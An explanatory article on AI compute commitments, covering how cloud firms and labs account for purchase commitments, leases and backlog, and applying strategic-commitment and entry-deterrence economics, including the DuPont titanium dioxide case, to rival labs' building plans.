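# Large AI compute commitments and how they change rivals' options

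## What a compute commitment is and who makes one

A compute commitment is a contract in which a company promises to pay for computing capacity that it will receive later, often several years later. This capacity, called compute, is used to train and run AI models, and companies measure it in chips, dollars or gigawatts of electric power. Most of these commitments come from the large cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle), which own or lease data centres and rent out the capacity, and from Meta, which builds mainly for its own products. Frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the most capable models, sign their own contracts with the cloud companies. By the autumn of 2026, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, each had several hundred billion dollars of commitments outstanding.

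Labs need compute to train new models, to run the experiments that show which models are worth training, and to answer customers' queries. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), ranks computing resources and the pay of top researchers as the labs' largest costs. A lab that runs short of compute serves its customers worse, and Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* says Anthropic has had to work with limited compute. New capacity takes years to build, so a lab that waits for customers before ordering will have little compute to serve them with. Labs therefore sign contracts far ahead of demand.

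### One gigawatt, from lab to lender

A lab that wants another gigawatt of capacity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, usually buys it as a cloud service. OpenAI and Anthropic do this and own no large data centres, according to Carpinelli and colleagues. They pay for reserved chip capacity, network bandwidth and storage, as Axios explains. Small customers pay for these by the hour at a posted price, while large ones negotiate a contract, typically with a minimum annual spend and capacity set aside for them. The first contract in the chain is therefore between the lab and a cloud company, most likely Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which together hold about 65% of the world's cloud market.

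The cloud company must now find its gigawatt, either by building a data centre or by leasing one. Alphabet (2026), in its quarterly filing for 30 June, describes its own data centres as multi-year projects in which it acquires land and buildings, does the construction, then secures and installs servers and network equipment. The time from buying an asset to putting it in service runs "from months to years". A company that leases signs with a data-centre developer, which finds the site, puts up the building with its power and cooling, and hands it to the tenant. Meta signed about $68 billion of such leases in July 2026, as BTW Media reported. They start in 2027 and 2028 and run for 18 to 20 years, so the wait between signature and start is between six months and two and a half years. Some of Alphabet's other leases don't begin until 2031, and some of Meta's don't begin until 2036.

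Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design the chips, Broadcom often jointly with a large data-centre operator such as Google. TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in Korea do most of the manufacturing, in plants that cost tens of billions of dollars each. Micron and several Asian firms supply the memory, and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro assemble the parts into racks. Carpinelli and colleagues describe the main segments of this hardware industry as oligopolies, with few sellers, high margins and high barriers to entry. Buyers respond by ordering early. Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon order Nvidia's chips years ahead, according to Axios. Alphabet also has long-term supply agreements that secure both components and future production capacity. In June 2026 it expected to work through most of these by 2030. By the end of September the agreements ran to 2032, according to *Purchase Commitments, Explained*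 (Sean, 2026), a comparison of company filings in the newsletter Second Order by TKN.

Power contracts last longest. Alphabet's energy agreements at the end of June had terms of two to 26 years, with obligations as late as 2054. Most are take-or-pay, meaning that the buyer must pay for a minimum quantity whether or not it uses the electricity, and they carry what Alphabet calls "substantive termination fees". The equipment that power suppliers need can also be slow to arrive, and Alphabet had guaranteed up to $7.6 billion of its energy partners' purchases of it. In Alphabet's *Data Center Energy Strategy Call Transcript 2025* (2025), its head of data-centre energy, Amanda Peterson Corio, said that the company now works from an "energy first" mindset and assesses a project's power supply at the outset.

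A data center has to be paid for before its tenant starts paying rent, so lenders are involved too. Meta's Hyperion project in Louisiana is one example, described in *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单”* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese finance site's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own most of the project, and Meta holds a minority stake. The joint venture raised about $27 billion by selling bonds. Meta is building the site and will rent it from 2029, and its rent will help repay the bondholders. The first lease term is only four years, with options to extend to 20. If Meta leaves before the 20 years are up, it must compensate the bondholders for any losses.

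Lenders may also rely on a third company that guarantees the tenant's rent. Alphabet was guaranteeing $48.0 billion of other firms' data-centre rent on 30 September 2026, up from $16.9 billion nine months earlier, and had promised another $27.7 billion, according to Sean (2026), in *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*. If a tenant defaults, Alphabet pays the rent and may take over the space. The lender can therefore rely on Alphabet's credit, so a developer with a little-known tenant can finance a building that it otherwise might not be able to.

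One company may fill several roles in this chain. Google runs a frontier lab (Google DeepMind), rents cloud capacity to outside customers, helps design its own chips, and guarantees other companies' leases. It can therefore supply a lab that it also competes with.

### Four accounting categories

Company accounts divide all of this into four categories, though news reports often call it all "spending". The same gigawatt of capacity can fall under each category in turn.

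*Capital expenditure* is money already spent on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $132.0 billion in the first nine months, by Sean's reading of its filing, up from $63.6 billion in the same months of 2025. Capacity that has been paid for may not be usable yet. On 30 September, Alphabet held $145.3 billion of assets not yet in service, mostly technical infrastructure under construction or in assembly. Depreciation, the yearly charge for wear and ageing, starts only when an asset is ready for use.

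A *purchase commitment* is a contract to buy goods or services later. The buyer discloses it in a footnote, and it stays off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers. If the supplier never delivers, the buyer generally does not have to pay.

A *lease not yet commenced* is a lease that both sides have signed but whose term has not begun. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) compares it to signing up for a holiday house for the next five summers. The household has promised the money, but a bank would not treat the promise like a mortgage. The lease moves onto the balance sheet as a liability when the landlord hands over the building. Until then, BTW Media points out, it is neither current debt nor evidence that the data centre is running.

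Sellers report *backlog*, which Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* defines as commitments in customer contracts, mainly for Google Cloud, that the company has not yet recognised as revenue. Google Cloud's backlog passed $460 billion in the first quarter of 2026, nearly twice its level a quarter earlier, Sundar Pichai said on Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). Alphabet's total was $567.7 billion by 30 September, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026). That total includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake.

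In the gigawatt example, the lab's contract is a purchase commitment for the lab and backlog for the cloud company. The cloud company's chip orders are also purchase commitments, and its agreement with the developer is a lease not yet commenced. Two or three years later, the chips arrive and become capital expenditure, the lease becomes a liability, and the backlog shrinks as the lab pays its bills. Adding the four categories across companies therefore counts the same gigawatt several times.

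### The filings for 30 September 2026

Even within one category, the figures can't be added across companies because each company defines the category differently. Sean compared how Alphabet, Meta and Amazon counted their commitments on the same date.

| | Alphabet | Meta | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main figure | $924.4 billion of material purchase commitments, of which $802.1 billion is multi-year | $454.5 billion of non-cancelable contractual commitments | $159.6 billion of agreements to acquire property and equipment |
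| Contents | Production capacity, components, energy, content licences, open purchase orders | Outside cloud capacity, servers, network gear, energy, consumer hardware | Property and equipment only; a separate line of $94.8 billion covers energy, digital content and software |
| Open orders | Included | Only if non-cancelable | Left out if for normal operations and generally cancellable |
| Variable price or volume | Contractual maximum (multi-year part) | Minimum | Minimum |
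| Leases not yet commenced, on top | $130.5 billion | $355.7 billion | $164.9 billion |

The three main figures add up to about $1.54 trillion, but the sum isn't meaningful because the companies include different things and count them differently. Alphabet's figure includes video rights, and Meta's includes headsets from its Reality Labs division. Alphabet counts the highest amount its multi-year contracts allow, while the other two count the lowest. Some spending may also be counted twice, because much of Meta's total is for cloud capacity from other companies, which have placed their own orders for the servers that will supply it.

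The differences are large enough to mislead. On these numbers, Alphabet has committed nearly six times as much as Amazon. But *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the companies' spending plans, reports that Amazon expects the larger capital expenditure for 2026, $220 billion against $195–205 billion for Google. Some of the gap in commitments may be real, since Alphabet has locked in supplies for many years ahead, but the totals don't show how much is real and how much comes from the counting rules.

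A company can also change how it counts its commitments. At the end of June, Alphabet reported $707.0 billion in multi-year commitments that it called "fixed or guaranteed", counting only the minimum for agreements with variable terms. Three months later, it reported $802.1 billion in multi-year commitments, this time counting variable terms at their maximum. The $95 billion increase probably comes from both new contracts and the new way of counting old ones.

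The timing of payments matters as much as the total. Alphabet must pay $213.4 billion of its $924.4 billion in commitments within 12 months. By the end of 2027, Meta must pay 37% of its commitments and Amazon nearly half of its $159.6 billion. Microsoft doesn't publish a total, but it warns investors that it may have to sign long-term purchase commitments to obtain scarce supplies.

Press headlines usually add the categories together. 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺总额飙升至8250亿美元 主要投向AI算力与基础设施* (2026) reports a total of about $825 billion for Meta, made up of $355.7 billion of leases, the $454.5 billion of contracts, and up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity that Meta must buy only to the extent that the provider does not sell it to other customers. Rijo gives a figure of $1.08 trillion for Alphabet, which must include something beyond the $924.4 billion of purchase commitments. Such totals are a fair first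 estimate of one company's future bills, but comparing them with a narrower count for another company would be misleading.

Lease totals can also differ because of their cut-off dates. BTW Media puts Meta's leases not yet commenced at the end of June at $279.0 billion, while the Wall Street Journal, as summarized by 金融界, puts them at $347 billion for the same date. The $68 billion difference matches the value of the leases Meta signed in July. A lease total can also leave out a good part of the exposure. For Hyperion, Meta discloses about $12.3 billion, which is the rent for the first four years. It records no liability for its promise to the bondholders because it thinks an early exit is unlikely.

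Comparing one company's commitments over time is safer. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) lists $182.9 billion of leases that had not yet started and $237.7 billion of non-cancelable contracts as of 31 March 2026. Six months later, both had nearly doubled. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) and Sean both put the contracts at $454.5 billion by then.

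### The size of the whole

Capital expenditure is the easiest category to compare across companies, though the total depends on which companies are included. According to Fitzgerald, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion for the full year, up from about $640 billion in their January plans. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so a lower figure for one year can reflect a delay rather than a decision to spend less.

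The market researcher TrendForce uses a wider list. It expects nine cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026, an increase of 106%, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, as Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports. The nine are Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. The credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings leaves out the Chinese companies and adds the rocket company SpaceX, which it now ranks among the large builders of AI infrastructure. *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reports that S&P expects investment by these six companies to pass $1.3 trillion by 2027. S&P also expects all six to spend more cash than their operations bring in during 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. They will have to raise the shortfall from lenders and shareholders,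 or shift it into leases and joint ventures like Hyperion.

Large technology companies' lease commitments have grown faster than their balance sheets show. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle had $662 billion of data-centre leases that had not yet begun, Fortune (2026) reported, citing the rating agency Moody's. By early August 2026 their total had reached about $1.09 trillion, nearly four times the roughly $285 billion of lease liabilities already on their books, according to Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026).

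The largest published totals count some spending more than once. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in FlowingData's *Trillions of dollars in AI spending not in the balance sheet yet*, found some $3 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at nine companies, compared with about $600 billion of capital expenditure over a year. Morgan Stanley, in figures published by Axios, found $1.1 trillion of leases at five cloud companies and $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments at those five plus Nvidia and Broadcom. Both lists include chip designers along with their customers. If Microsoft orders chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia orders memory to put in them, the total includes the memory both in the price of Microsoft's chips and as Nvidia's own purchase. The totals are a reasonable guide to the volume of contracts outstanding along the whole supply chain, but they overstate what AI data centres will cost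 their final buyers by an amount that nobody has published.

We also can't tell from a contract's size alone whether it matters to anyone except the two parties that signed it. A server order that Amazon can cancel may be worth as much as a 20-year lease that Meta can't. But a rival planning its own data centre, a memory maker considering a new plant and a bank setting an interest rate would all have reason to treat the two contracts differently, if they can tell them apart.

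## When spending becomes a strategic commitment

Rivals have a reason to react to a contract when it changes what the buyer will do later. A company locked into a 20-year lease will probably fill the building even if the market turns out to be crowded, because it owes the rent either way. If it had only a server order it could cancel next month, it might hold back instead. Economists call a choice like the lease a strategic commitment because it is visible, costly to reverse, and changes rivals' best course of action.

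A firm can gain by limiting its own options. Heinrich von Stackelberg showed in 1934 that when two firms compete on quantity, a firm that fixes a large output first earns more than it would if both chose at the same time. Thomas Schelling extended the point to military conflicts and social life in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), according to *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014). Schelling was interested in threats. People tend not to believe a threat that would hurt the person making it, unless that person has first arranged things so that they would want to carry it out.

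Michael Spence applied this to factories in 1977, arguing that an established firm could make its threats credible by investing irrevocably in capacity. Older theory had assumed that a newcomer would expect the established firm to keep its output unchanged, according to University of Ferrara lecture slides on Avinash Dixit's *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1979). Dixit instead worked out what the established firm would want to do once the newcomer had arrived. The paper appeared in a journal in 1980, and its model is still the standard one.

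### Three conditions

Glenn Ellison, an economist at MIT, set out the general form of such models in a 2022 lecture. One firm makes an investment, and a potential rival sees it and decides whether to pay the cost of entering the market. Then the two firms compete, or the first firm has the market to itself. The investment can be a factory, an advertising campaign or the choice of a charging port for a phone, so long as the firm can't undo it and get its money back.

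The investment can influence the rival only under three conditions. The rival must be able to see it. The firm must lose a good part of the money if it changes its mind, or the rival will expect it to back out. And the investment must change how the firm behaves later, usually by making extra output cheap, in a way that changes the rival's best response.

A threat becomes a commitment only when a company backs it with money it can't recover. Suppose a cloud company warns a newcomer that it will halve its prices if the newcomer opens a data centre. If halving prices would cost the cloud company more than sharing the market once the data centre is open, the newcomer can ignore the warning. An announcement of future spending is similarly weak because the company can revise it at the next quarterly results. It becomes more credible if the company then borrows or signs contracts based on it.

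Spending isn't a strategic commitment just because it is large. A $10 billion headquarters is visible and hard to resell, but it doesn't lower the company's cost of supplying each additional unit of compute, so a rival has no reason to change its plans. A secret $10 billion chip contract would change the company's own behaviour but wouldn't affect a rival's plans.

Firms also buy capacity because they have customers for it. To isolate the strategic part, Ellison compares the investment with what the firm would have chosen if its rival could not see it. Even if there is no difference, the purchase can still deter the rival when the capacity that suits the firm's own customers already makes entry unprofitable, so spending can work as a commitment without being intended as one.

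### A worked example

In a numerical example of Dixit's argument, an incumbent and a rival can make the same product, and the price is 120 minus their total output. Each unit costs 20 to produce and needs capacity that costs 40, so a firm with no existing capacity pays 60 per unit. The rival must also pay 144 to enter.

If neither firm has built anything and they choose at the same time, each firm's most profitable output is half the difference between 60 and the other's output. Both then make 20 units. The price is 80, and each firm earns 20 per unit, or 400 in total. The rival enters because 400 is more than 144.

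Now suppose the first firm builds capacity before the rival decides, and can't recover the 40 per unit it spends. Only the running cost of 20 then matters when it chooses its output, so its best output rises to half of (100 minus the rival's output), up to its capacity. The rival still has to pay 60 per unit. If the first firm has capacity for 36 units, the rival's best reply is to produce 12. The price would then fall to 72, and the rival would earn 12 on each unit, or 144 in all, which only just covers the cost of entry. The rival therefore stays out, and the first firm sells its 36 units at a price of 84 and earns 864 after paying for the capacity.

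| First firm's output | Rival's best reply | Rival's profit before the entry cost | Does the rival enter? | First firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (no prior commitment) | 20 | 400 | Yes | 400 |
| 30 | 15 | 225 | Yes | 450 |
| 36 | 12 | 144 | No | 864 |

The rival has to believe that the first firm would use all 36 units against it. That belief is reasonable because, if the rival made 12 units, the first firm would want to make 44, so it would run at full capacity. Keeping the rival out is also cheap. A monopolist with no threat of entry would build 30 units and earn 900, so building six more lowers the first firm's profit by only 36, to 864. If the rival entered, the first firm could earn at most 450.

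However much capacity the first firm builds, it can't credibly threaten to make more than about 46.7 units against an entrant, because it wouldn't want to. At that output the rival would earn about 44. If entry cost less than 44, no amount of capacity would keep the rival out, and the first firm would do best to build 30 units and share the market. If entry cost more than 225, the 30 units that a monopolist would build anyway would be enough to keep the rival out. Ellison, following the economist Joe Bain, calls entry accommodated when the first firm shares the market with the rival, blockaded when it can ignore the rival, and deterred when it has to build extra to keep the rival out.

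Dixit disagreed with Spence about whether an established firm would hold idle capacity to deter rivals. In Spence's model, the firm keeps spare plants and threatens to run them if anyone enters. According to *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business, this result relied on an equilibrium that was not subgame-perfect, meaning it included a threat the firm would not want to carry out. In the example above, the first firm never leaves capacity idle, because with the capacity paid for and no rival in the market, it would like to make 50 units, more than it could credibly make against an entrant. Capacity that keeps a rival out can therefore look the same as ordinary capacity in full use.

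Other assumptions change this result. *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (Allen, Deneckere, Faith and colleagues, 2000) lets the firms compete on price after choosing their capacity, and finds that the established firm may then hold idle capacity. *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction* (Bagwell and Ramey, 1996) adds fixed costs that a firm can avoid by leaving the market. An entrant can then build so much capacity that the established firm does better to leave, and to prevent this the established firm typically has to build less at the start. So even in theory, moving first with a large investment is not always an advantage.

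### Capacity that can be resold

Suppose now that the first firm can sell any unit of capacity for 30 once it knows whether the rival has entered. Using a unit then costs it 50, made up of 20 to run it and 30 in forgone resale value. Its best output against an entrant is half of (70 minus the rival's output), so the first firm makes about 26.7 units and the rival about 16.7. The rival earns about 278, well above its entry cost, so it enters. Building 36 units would not deter the rival, because it can work out that the first firm would sell about nine of them, at a loss of 10 each, if it entered.

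At a resale price of *r*, the most capacity the first firm can credibly hold against an entrant is (140 − 2*r*)/3. That is 46.7 units if used capacity is worthless and 20 units if it resells at cost, the same as with no commitment. The firm can credibly hold 36 units only if *r* is 16 or less, so at least 60% of the purchase price must be unrecoverable. A smaller sunk cost can't keep the rival out, but it can still raise the first firm's profit. With 26.7 units, the firm earns 444 alongside the rival, compared with 400 if it had not moved first.

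Labs and cloud companies can often sublet chips, which has the same effect as resale. A lab that uses surplus chips itself gives up the rent it could have charged for them. If that rent would cover three-quarters of what the chips cost, as in the example, a rival can expect the lab to cut its own use when competition arrives. The rent also changes with the market, so a purchase hardly binds a lab during a shortage, when subletting is easy, but binds it tightly during a glut, when few others want the chips. How binding a compute commitment is therefore depends on what the chips would rent for in the conditions that would make the lab want to leave, which may be far less than today's rent.

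Subletting also keeps the capacity in the market, and the tenant may be the rival that the purchase was supposed to discourage.

The strength of a spending commitment depends on how much of the total cost the company would still bear if it changed its mind. A right to cancel reduces that amount, as does the ability to resell what was bought. A take-or-pay contract can therefore be a stronger commitment than a completed purchase of chips, even before the buyer has paid anything under the contract, and even though only the purchase counts as capital expenditure.

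### Retreat or match

The example has one firm in the market and one outside. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all in the market and have already paid their entry costs, so another company's capacity is unlikely to keep any of them out. It may still change how much they build, and the theory allows for either an increase or a decrease.

In Dixit's example, the rival's best reply is to cut its output by half a unit for every extra unit the first firm commits to, because the extra output lowers the price the rival can get. Economists call two firms' choices strategic substitutes when a more aggressive move by one reduces what the other would gain from being slightly more aggressive itself, and strategic complements when it increases that gain. *Multimarket Oligopoly*, a 1983 working paper by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer that became a journal article in 1985, showed that this distinction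 helps determine whether a firm's aggression in one market helps or hurts it strategically in another.

Competition on price usually gives the opposite result to competition on quantity. Suppose two firms sell similar products. Each firm's sales are 100, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price, and each unit costs 20 to make. Both charge about 46.7 and earn about 1,422. One of them can sink money into a plant that cuts its unit cost to 10. If the rival never learns of the plant and keeps its price unchanged, the plant adds 583 to the firm's profit, before the cost of building it. If the rival sees the plant, it expects a price cut and lowers its own price to 45.3. The gain then falls to 541, so a plant costing 560 would be worth building only if it stayed secret.

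This is why Bulow and colleagues concluded that with strategic complements, firms will invest less than they otherwise would. Earlier researchers stressed excess capacity because they focused more on whether an entrant could make a profit at all than on how an established competitor would adjust.

In 1984, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole turned these results into a general classification, which Ellison's lecture sets out. An investment makes a firm *tough* if it lowers the rival's profit once both firms have adjusted, and *soft* if it raises that profit. Building a plant with lower production costs is tough. A burrito shop that advertises burritos in general is making a soft investment, because the shop next door gains customers too. The table shows whether a firm should invest more or less than it otherwise would. When the firm wants to keep a rival out, the baseline is what a monopolist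 facing no threat of entry would invest. When it accepts that the rival will compete, the baseline is what it would invest if the rival couldn't see the investment.

| Effect of the investment | To keep a rival out | To live with a rival, strategic substitutes | To live with a rival, strategic complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | Invest more | Invest more | Invest less |
| Soft | Invest less | Invest less | Invest more |

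A firm that wants to keep a rival out should always do what hurts the rival, but if it has to accept the rival's presence, it should do so only if their actions are strategic substitutes. Ellison adds that actions aren't always strategic complements under price competition, because that depends on the shape of demand.

Compute could fit either column for living with a rival. While it is scarce and labs sell all they can supply, capacity limits sales much as in Dixit's example, and one lab's build-out should lower the return on another's. If labs have capacity to spare, they are more likely to compete on price, and a visible build-out may lead to price cuts that hurt all of them. Neither example allows for customers who mostly want the best model. In such a market, a lab that falls behind could lose most of its revenue, so a rival's larger training budget might give it more reason to match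 that spending. The theory can't show which of these forces is strongest, and anyone who claims that a big contract will "scare off" competitors is assuming that the firms' choices are substitutes.

### What rivals can see

In Dixit's model, the rival knows exactly how much capacity the first firm has. A company looking at a competitor's compute contracts knows much less. It may see a total in a footnote, compiled under the competitor's own counting rules, and learn little about the competitor's right to cancel.

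Bagwell's *Commitment and observability in games* (1995) found that even a slight error in what the second firm observes can eliminate the advantage of moving first. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer illustrate the problem with a small game in which a leader chooses a moderate or large output and a follower chooses a moderate or small one. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower: moderate | Follower: small |
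|---|---|---|
| Leader: moderate | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| Leader: large | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

If the follower can't see the leader's choice, both choose a moderate output and each earn 6. If the follower sees it perfectly, the leader chooses the large output and earns 7, because the follower does best to choose the small one.

Suppose the follower sees the leader's choice correctly 99 times in 100. If the follower is certain that the leader will choose the large output, it will treat any sign of a moderate output as an error and still choose the small output. The leader can then switch to the moderate output and earn 10. A follower who understands this can't be certain that the leader will choose the large output. The only stable outcome in which neither firm randomises is the one with no commitment, where both earn 6.

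Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that the result depends on ruling out randomised choices. If the firms may randomise, Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium, which is close to the perfect-observation one when the error is small. In the game above, with a 1% error, the leader chooses the large output about 99.5% of the time. A follower who sees signs of a moderate output acts on them about three times in four, which is often enough that the leader gains nothing by switching to that output. The leader earns 6.98 on average, almost the full 7. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the reply to games with more players. They showed that, exceptional payoffs aside, small errors always leave at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation almost unchanged.

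A laboratory experiment also found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, people played four versions of a similar game, each with a signal of different quality.

Having to pay for information causes a similar problem. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if the follower must pay even a small cost to observe the leader, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if it could not observe the leader. A follower who is already sure what the leader has done won't pay to check. Commitment regains its value when the model allows for players who are not fully rational.

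Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's objection is broader. Both negative results hold only if the follower is certain what the leader will do, so that looking would tell it nothing. Real firms are unsure of each other's costs, beliefs and good sense, so they have a reason to look. This seems persuasive for AI, where companies don't know each other's plans and analysts put much effort into reading company filings for clues.

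The leader must also expect the follower to see its choice. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer analysed a version of the game in which the leader doesn't know whether the follower can do so. If the leader thinks the chance is at least 75%, there is an equilibrium in which it commits to the large output. At two-thirds or less it chooses the moderate output, and in between there is no equilibrium without randomising. The exact thresholds depend on the payoffs in the table, but the general point applies to compute. A company that hopes to influence its rivals has a reason to publicise a binding contract, and its rivals have a reason to check whether it really is binding.

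### DuPont's titanium dioxide plants

Makers of paint, paper and plastics use titanium dioxide as a white pigment and have no good substitute for it. In 1978 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged the chemical company DuPont with trying to monopolise the American market for it, partly by building enough capacity to capture nearly all the growth in demand. The case record, in the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (1980), draws on DuPont's internal planning documents and shows in unusual detail how a company built ahead of its rivals.

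DuPont had spent years learning to make the pigment from cheap, low-grade ore, and no competitor could do the same. This gave it no large cost advantage until around 1970, when the price of high-grade ore rose sharply and new pollution rules raised costs at plants that used an older sulphuric acid process. By early 1972 DuPont's costs were well below its competitors'.

DuPont decided that year to use its advantage to grow. It refused to license its process, sped up the expansion of two existing plants and planned a large new one at De Lisle, Mississippi. It expected to supply all the growth in demand through the 1980s and to hold about 65% of the market by 1985. It reviewed the plan in 1975, during a recession, and continued with it. The FTC's lawyers argued that DuPont had also set its prices high enough to pay for the expansion but too low to make expansion worthwhile for competitors. DuPont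 denied this.

DuPont's market share rose from about 30% in 1972 to 42% in 1977. Total consumption was about the same in both years, so competitors' combined sales must have fallen by roughly a sixth. The administrative law judge found that no competitor had started an expansion programme since 1970. With demand flat, however, DuPont cut its forecast of its 1985 market share to about 55%.

This looks like Dixit's example, since DuPont built large, low-cost plants early and its rivals did not expand, but the rivals had other reasons to hold back. Their costs were higher, and demand wasn't growing. Two of them, PPG and NL Industries, had closed plants in early 1972 because of the price of ore, before DuPont's managers took their growth plan to the company's executive committee in May. The rivals had also not expanded since 1970, two years before the plan. The case shows that a company can build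 ahead of demand to try to take the market's growth, and that rivals may stay small while it does. It can't show how much of their restraint came from DuPont's new plants and how much from its cheaper process, which would have hurt them anyway.

The judge dismissed the complaint in 1979, and the FTC upheld the dismissal in October 1980 because it considered the expansion reasonable and "consistent with its own technological capacity and market opportunities". The FTC compared the case with a 1945 ruling against Alcoa, an aluminium producer with 90% of its market that had repeatedly added capacity ahead of demand. It noted that the Alcoa court had not examined economies of scale or whether the new capacity matched forecasts of demand. DuPont's expansion did match forecasts, and it could be done efficiently only with large plants, even though such plants would tend to restrict competitors'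 growth. On this reasoning, a company may build capacity that discourages its rivals as long as it has a sound business case for that capacity.

### How common is it?

One well-documented company may be an exception. *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry* (Lieberman, 1987) looked for the same behaviour in 38 chemical product industries, using individual cases and statistical models of when firms invest. It found that established firms rarely built excess capacity in advance to deter entry. They and new entrants generally invested in similar ways. Since entrants have no motive to keep newcomers out, this similarity is evidence against a widespread effort to do so.

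This is strong evidence against Spence's model, in which plants sit idle, but weaker evidence against Dixit's, in which the firm that deters entry runs at full capacity. A study that looks for excess capacity could miss a firm that built 36 units when 30 would have suited it best, then used all 36. The similarity between entrants and established firms is harder to reconcile with Dixit's model.

*Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries* (Lieberman, 1987), a companion study of 39 chemical industries, examined how established firms responded to new entrants. In industries with few sellers, established firms invested faster after a newcomer arrived but cut back when another established firm expanded. Lieberman did not find this difference in less concentrated industries. The big AI companies are established competitors of one another, so cutting back is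 the closer parallel, though chemical makers sell a more uniform product and their technology changes more slowly.

Ellison's lecture slides, *Strategic Investment*, describe later research that looked for deterrence where researchers could tell when entry was likely. Deterrence should matter most in medium-sized markets, because small markets attract no entrants and large ones attract them whatever the established firm does. Ellison and a co-author studied 63 branded drugs that lost patent protection between 1986 and 1992. Advertising a drug also raises demand for its generic copies, so a firm that wants to deter entry should advertise less. Advertising was indeed lowest in the second-smallest fifth of markets, where generic entry was most uncertain, but the result was only marginally significant.

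The evidence from airlines is clearer. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that airlines cut fares on a route when the low-cost carrier Southwest was about to serve both end points but did not yet fly between them. A later study of 109 routes with one dominant airline found the largest cuts where Southwest's entry was moderately likely. Firms seem to respond to the threat of entry, but these studies concern fares and advertising, which firms can change far more quickly than a factory or a data centre.

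In Judith Chevalier's work on American supermarkets, committing to heavy debt made firms weaker. In the late 1980s, 19 of the 50 largest chains went through leveraged buyouts, in which the buyer loads the company with debt. New competitors were more likely to enter cities where these chains owned a larger share of the stores, and there was weaker evidence that existing rivals expanded more there. Heavy debt can make it harder for a firm to expand or keep its prices low, and rivals can take advantage of that. A company that borrows heavily to build data centres may therefore face opposing effects, because the sunk capacity makes it a tougher competitor but the debt may weaken it.

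## How binding AI compute contracts are

AI companies use the word "commitment" for anything from a figure in an investor presentation to a data centre that is already running. These commitments differ in how much the company would lose by backing out and how much of that loss its rivals can see. The table ranks six kinds, roughly from least to most binding.

| Kind of commitment | Example | Cost of leaving | What rivals can see |
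|---|---|---|---|
| Stated target | OpenAI's $600 billion of compute by 2030 | Nothing under contract | The number, but little of what is in it |
| Letter of intent | Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI | Lost time and some reputation | The announcement |
| Framework with an "up to" cap | Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, up to $120.5 billion | Payments for an initial period, then for 90 days' notice | The cap, monthly rate and notice period |
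| Contract in tranches | Anthropic's contract with Microsoft, at least $44.9 billion | The unpaid minimum, except for tranches that Microsoft doesn't deliver | The minimum, dates and exits |
| Take-or-pay contract | Anthropic's contract with Amazon, at least $110.0 billion | The whole unpaid minimum, unless Amazon is at fault | The minimum, dates and exits, but not unit prices |
| Capacity already built | SpaceX's Colossus data centres | The building cost, less whatever other tenants would pay | The site itself, and sometimes the number of chips |

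### OpenAI's targets

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years for roughly 30 gigawatts of capacity. The total included both signed cloud contracts, such as one with Oracle for about $300 billion, and chip plans that still had no final contract. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. In July it gave a figure of $856 billion for 2026 to 2030 in a presentation prepared for a computing deal, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

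The three figures differ in scope and period. February's covered compute, while July's covered computing power and infrastructure, so Stan cautions that part of the 43% increase may come from the wider definition. Averaged over their periods, the plans come to about $175 billion a year in November, $120 billion in February and $171 billion in July. If the definitions are at all comparable, OpenAI lowered its planned annual spending and then raised it almost back to the November level.

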